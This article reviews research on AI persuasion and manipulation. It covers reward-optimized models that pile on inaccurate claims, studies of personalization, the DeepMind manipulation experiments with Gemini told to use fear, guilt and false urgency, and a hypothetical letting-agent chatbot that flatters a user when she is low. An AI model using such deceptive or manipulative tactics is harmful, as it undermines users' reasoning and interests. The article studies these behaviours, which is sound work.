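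The researchers checked the claims with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. Its scores on a sample correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84). It rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than inaccurate, but the share was lower in the more persuasive settings. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. Using the reward model lowered the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

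The researchers also selected the 500 conversations they expected to be the most persuasive, given the model, training and instructions. These shifted opinions by 15.9 points. In these conversations, the AI made an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across the study. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

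False claims do not seem to have been more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. It is more likely that accuracy fell because a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of correct ones. The reward favoured having more claims, and because the reward model predicted only the change in opinion, an invented statistic could score as highly as a real one.

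Later experiments also suggest that how much the AI writes matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) set AI systems against 56 elite debaters, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

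Participants could hardly tell when the claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims correlated only weakly (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up, so users' ratings would do little to discourage such claims.

### Do personal details help?

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using information about the user to make a model more persuasive. They put it in the prompt, trained models on conversations that included it, and gave it to the reward model that picked the replies. In all three methods, the information included the user's initial opinion and the reasons for it. The second and third methods also used details such as age, gender and political party. No method increased persuasion by more than one point.

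*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to find that personal details matter much more. The 900 participants each debated another person or GPT-4 online for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

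Compared with a human opponent who had no details, GPT-4 with details raised the odds of higher agreement with the opponent's side by 81.2%. The paper also expresses this as a probability:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 64.4%

When GPT-4 had details about its opponents, it was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. This figure is not the share of opponents whose minds GPT-4 changed. Without the details, GPT-4 had no significant advantage over people, and having them did not measurably help people persuade.

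Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal details isolates their effect. The paper originally reported a significant difference (P = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) attributed this to a calculation error. The corrected P value is 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The details raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of 2.9% to an increase of 127.6%. The study therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive than people, but not that the details were the reason.

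The two studies no longer contradict each other, because a small benefit also fits Salvi and colleagues' results. Their experiment had only 150 debates for each version of GPT-4, too few to detect an effect as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

Differences in design could also make personal details more useful in the debates. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not win by listing many facts, and choosing the right argument mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues' models had up to ten rounds to learn what the user thought. Even without personal information, they could respond to what people wrote, which would leave less for a profile to add.

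*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* compared people's views after they read messages written by GPT-4. Messages tailored to the reader were no more persuasive than general ones. This may be because the best argument on an issue is much the same for everyone, or because GPT-4 misjudged what particular groups believe. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) stress that their study tested one model and one way of prompting it, and that they expect others to find an advantage in tailoring.

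Matz and colleagues found an effect in 2024 when they matched messages to people's personality or politics. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the outcomes included how much people were willing to pay or donate and how persuasive they thought a message was. People can find a message persuasive without changing their minds.

The newest studies also have mixed results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), tailored appeals raised more donations than general ones in one of two experiments. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worst in both, so a mistaken inference about someone can be worse than making no inference. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, 2026), an assistant argued against experts' recommendations in an invented scenario about which none of the 407 participants had a prior opinion. The most persuasive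 version had a neutral tone and did not tailor its arguments.

In their own experiment, Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some of the chatbots remembered earlier sessions or had a profile of the user. Repeated conversations had a greater effect than personalisation on how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it, but personalisation did affect what they told it and how they responded to advice.

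*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies and found that language models were about as persuasive as people. Differences in how the studies used the models explained 82% of the variation in results. Some of that fit may be chance, because there were only 12 estimates, but the result supports the view that study design accounts for much of the disagreement between studies.

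Most of these figures are averages, which can hide a large effect on a few people, as in the simulation where only 2% of users were easily led. Even if personal details make a model only slightly more persuasive on average, using them could still harm someone who is lonely or in debt.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

An inaccurate claim can persuade someone unfairly, but so can a true one. Five tests come up in philosophy, law and companies' rules:

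- **Deception:** does the reply leave the user with a false belief?
- **Bypassing reason:** does it work without the user weighing reasons?
- **Exploiting weakness:** does it depend on a fear, a bias or a bad moment?
- **Harming interests:** does it lead the user to do something that is bad for them?
- **Hiddenness:** would it lose its force if the user knew how it was meant to work?

The chatbot gives three replies to the woman who is planning a café. The first answers her question about why her customer numbers matter so much. The chatbot explains that she pays nearly the same rent and wages on a quiet day as on a busy one, so she loses money if too few customers come. It leaves out tax and loan interest to keep the explanation simple.

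The second reply comes from a letting agent's chatbot instructed to get her to sign a lease. She has written that she is tired of "asking permission". The chatbot lists the real advantages of the premises, calls the lease her chance to stop asking permission, and does not mention that the street is empty in winter.

In the third, she writes late at night after her manager has humiliated her. The chatbot has learned from earlier chats that she agrees more readily when she feels low. It tells her that she is far too gifted for that office and that the lease is ready to sign.

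| Test | Simplified explanation | One-sided case in her own words | Flattery when she is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | No, unless the omission changes the answer | Arguable: each statement is true, but the overall picture may be false | Yes, if the praise is undeserved |
| Bypassing reason | No | Partly: she gets reasons, but only for one side | Yes |
| Exploiting weakness | No | Only if the phrase plays on an insecurity | Yes |
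| Harming interests | No | Depends on the lease | Depends on the lease |
| Hiddenness | No | Yes, if she expects neutral advice | Yes |

The tests give the same result for the simplified explanation, provided that tax and interest would not turn a profit into a loss. They differ most on the one-sided case. A label saying that the chatbot works for the letting agent would leave much less hidden from her, but she would still not know about the empty street. Using her own phrase might only make the offer easier to understand, or it might stop her from asking about winter trade.

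In the case of the flattery, people disagree about whether the result matters. If the lease turned out well, the chatbot would have done her no harm, but it would still have used her bad evening to get her to sign. If it had used the same praise to persuade her to see a doctor, many people would forgive it. But an honest and balanced argument can lead someone to sign a bad lease, and hardly anyone would call that manipulation.

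*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from undermining someone's ability to reason. It occurs in every case of manipulation, so on this view the flattery is wrong whatever happens to the café. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and the result is bad for the person.

The paper's definition also requires the influence to be deliberate, and this is difficult to apply to a trained model. If a reward model has learned that praise late at night predicts agreement, the chatbot may flatter users at that hour even though nobody chose the tactic. The effect on the user is the same as if someone had, so anyone testing such systems has to examine how replies influence users as well as what people intended.

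### Measuring manipulation

The Google DeepMind researchers measured both harms in nine experiments with 10,101 people. Gemini 3 Pro argued for a policy, an investment or a food supplement. The researchers instructed one version to use manipulative tactics, and another with the same hidden goal not to deceive anyone or invent information. A third group of participants read one-sided cards instead of talking to the model. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants for their final view and whether they would act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

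For the policy conversations, a language model checked every reply for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the version that was not. The two versions were about equally good at changing people's views on policy, and both did better than the cards. In an exploratory analysis, appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of opinion, and disparaging other groups was correlated with more. These correlations do not show that the tactics caused the difference.

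Developers would therefore learn little about a model's influence by counting only its tactics, and they could not tell manipulation from good arguments by measuring only changes of opinion. For this reason, the paper calls its outcome measure "persuasive efficacy". Results also varied by subject and country. The model had the most influence on financial decisions and the least on health, where one version did worse than the cards at strengthening the views people already held. The researchers did not test highly personalised techniques, such as the late-night flattery, on vulnerable people.

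### Company rules and the European ban

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules cover manipulation as well as tone. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to steer users by concealing facts or emphasising them selectively, which would rule out the one-sided case if the chatbot offered it as neutral advice. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to appeal to emotions if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but not to exploit psychological weaknesses. Under its version of the hiddenness test, something has probably gone wrong if Claude would not be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them. Both companies let their models write a persuasive essay when a user asks for one.

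Such rules have two gaps. A chatbot can change people's opinions without being instructed to persuade, as *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports from spoken conversations. A company's rules also do not bind someone who runs an open model, and the small Llama model matched GPT-4o's persuasiveness with only a reward model to choose its replies.

The EU's AI Act goes further, with two relevant bans in Article 5. The first covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the second covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, a disability, or their social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system aims to materially distort someone's behaviour, or does so in effect, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Under the first ban, the technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to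 make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made.

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that a system is illegal only if it meets all the conditions of a ban. The simplified explanation meets none of them. The one-sided case might count as deceptive, but a court would also have to find that it impaired her decision and was likely to cause significant harm. The flattery looks like a manipulative technique, and losing her savings could be significant harm. The second ban covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability or economic situation, so it would probably not protect her just because she was having a bad evening. It might if she were deep in debt and the chatbot used that.

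The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain the conditions of both bans together. According to AI Law Decoded's *Prohibited AI Practices Under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines do not treat personalised advertising as prohibited in itself, and a material distortion means a substantial effect on behaviour, not just any influence. According to the commentary, a checkout page that adds pressure when a customer hesitates is much closer to being prohibited.

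The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, as the compliance company Modulos notes. But the rules for enforcing them took effect only on 2 August 2026, and member states were still designating the responsible authorities before then. Regulators and courts have had little time to decide how much flattery or selective emphasis the law allows.

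The requirement of significant harm also makes the law hard to use before a product's release. Researchers cannot ethically cause such harm in an experiment, so *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* used small stakes and counted manipulative tactics even when they failed.

### Persuasion that helps people

Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed, answering the reasons each person gave. Belief dropped after three rounds, and a follow-up two months later still found an effect. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on AI persuasion, calls the drop relatively large because most other attempts to reduce such beliefs do little. It also points out that the experiment had no human persuaders for comparison, so it cannot show that AI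 does this better than a well-informed person.

This kind of tailoring addresses the person's own reasons, unlike matching a message to their age or mood. If the facts are right, it passes the tests for deception and for bypassing reason. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports a similar advantage for context-aware replies to hostile posts. But the same ability can also mislead people, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

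Charities could also benefit from persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also reports that AI could get people to sign real petitions. A small campaign that cannot afford canvassers might gain more from persuasive AI than a large one, though wealthy organisations may have access to better systems.

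Conversations full of facts could also leave people better informed, but only if the facts are true, which participants could not reliably judge for themselves. Making models more accurate may not make them much less persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, training open models to imitate the most persuasive chats raised the share of their claims that were accurate by 4.9 percentage points without making them less persuasive. The researchers did not test a reward that combined persuasion with accuracy.

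A single conversation can do only limited good or harm, because most of its effect on opinions fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. These experiments did not test daily use of the same chatbot, where people could hear its arguments again before the effect wears off.
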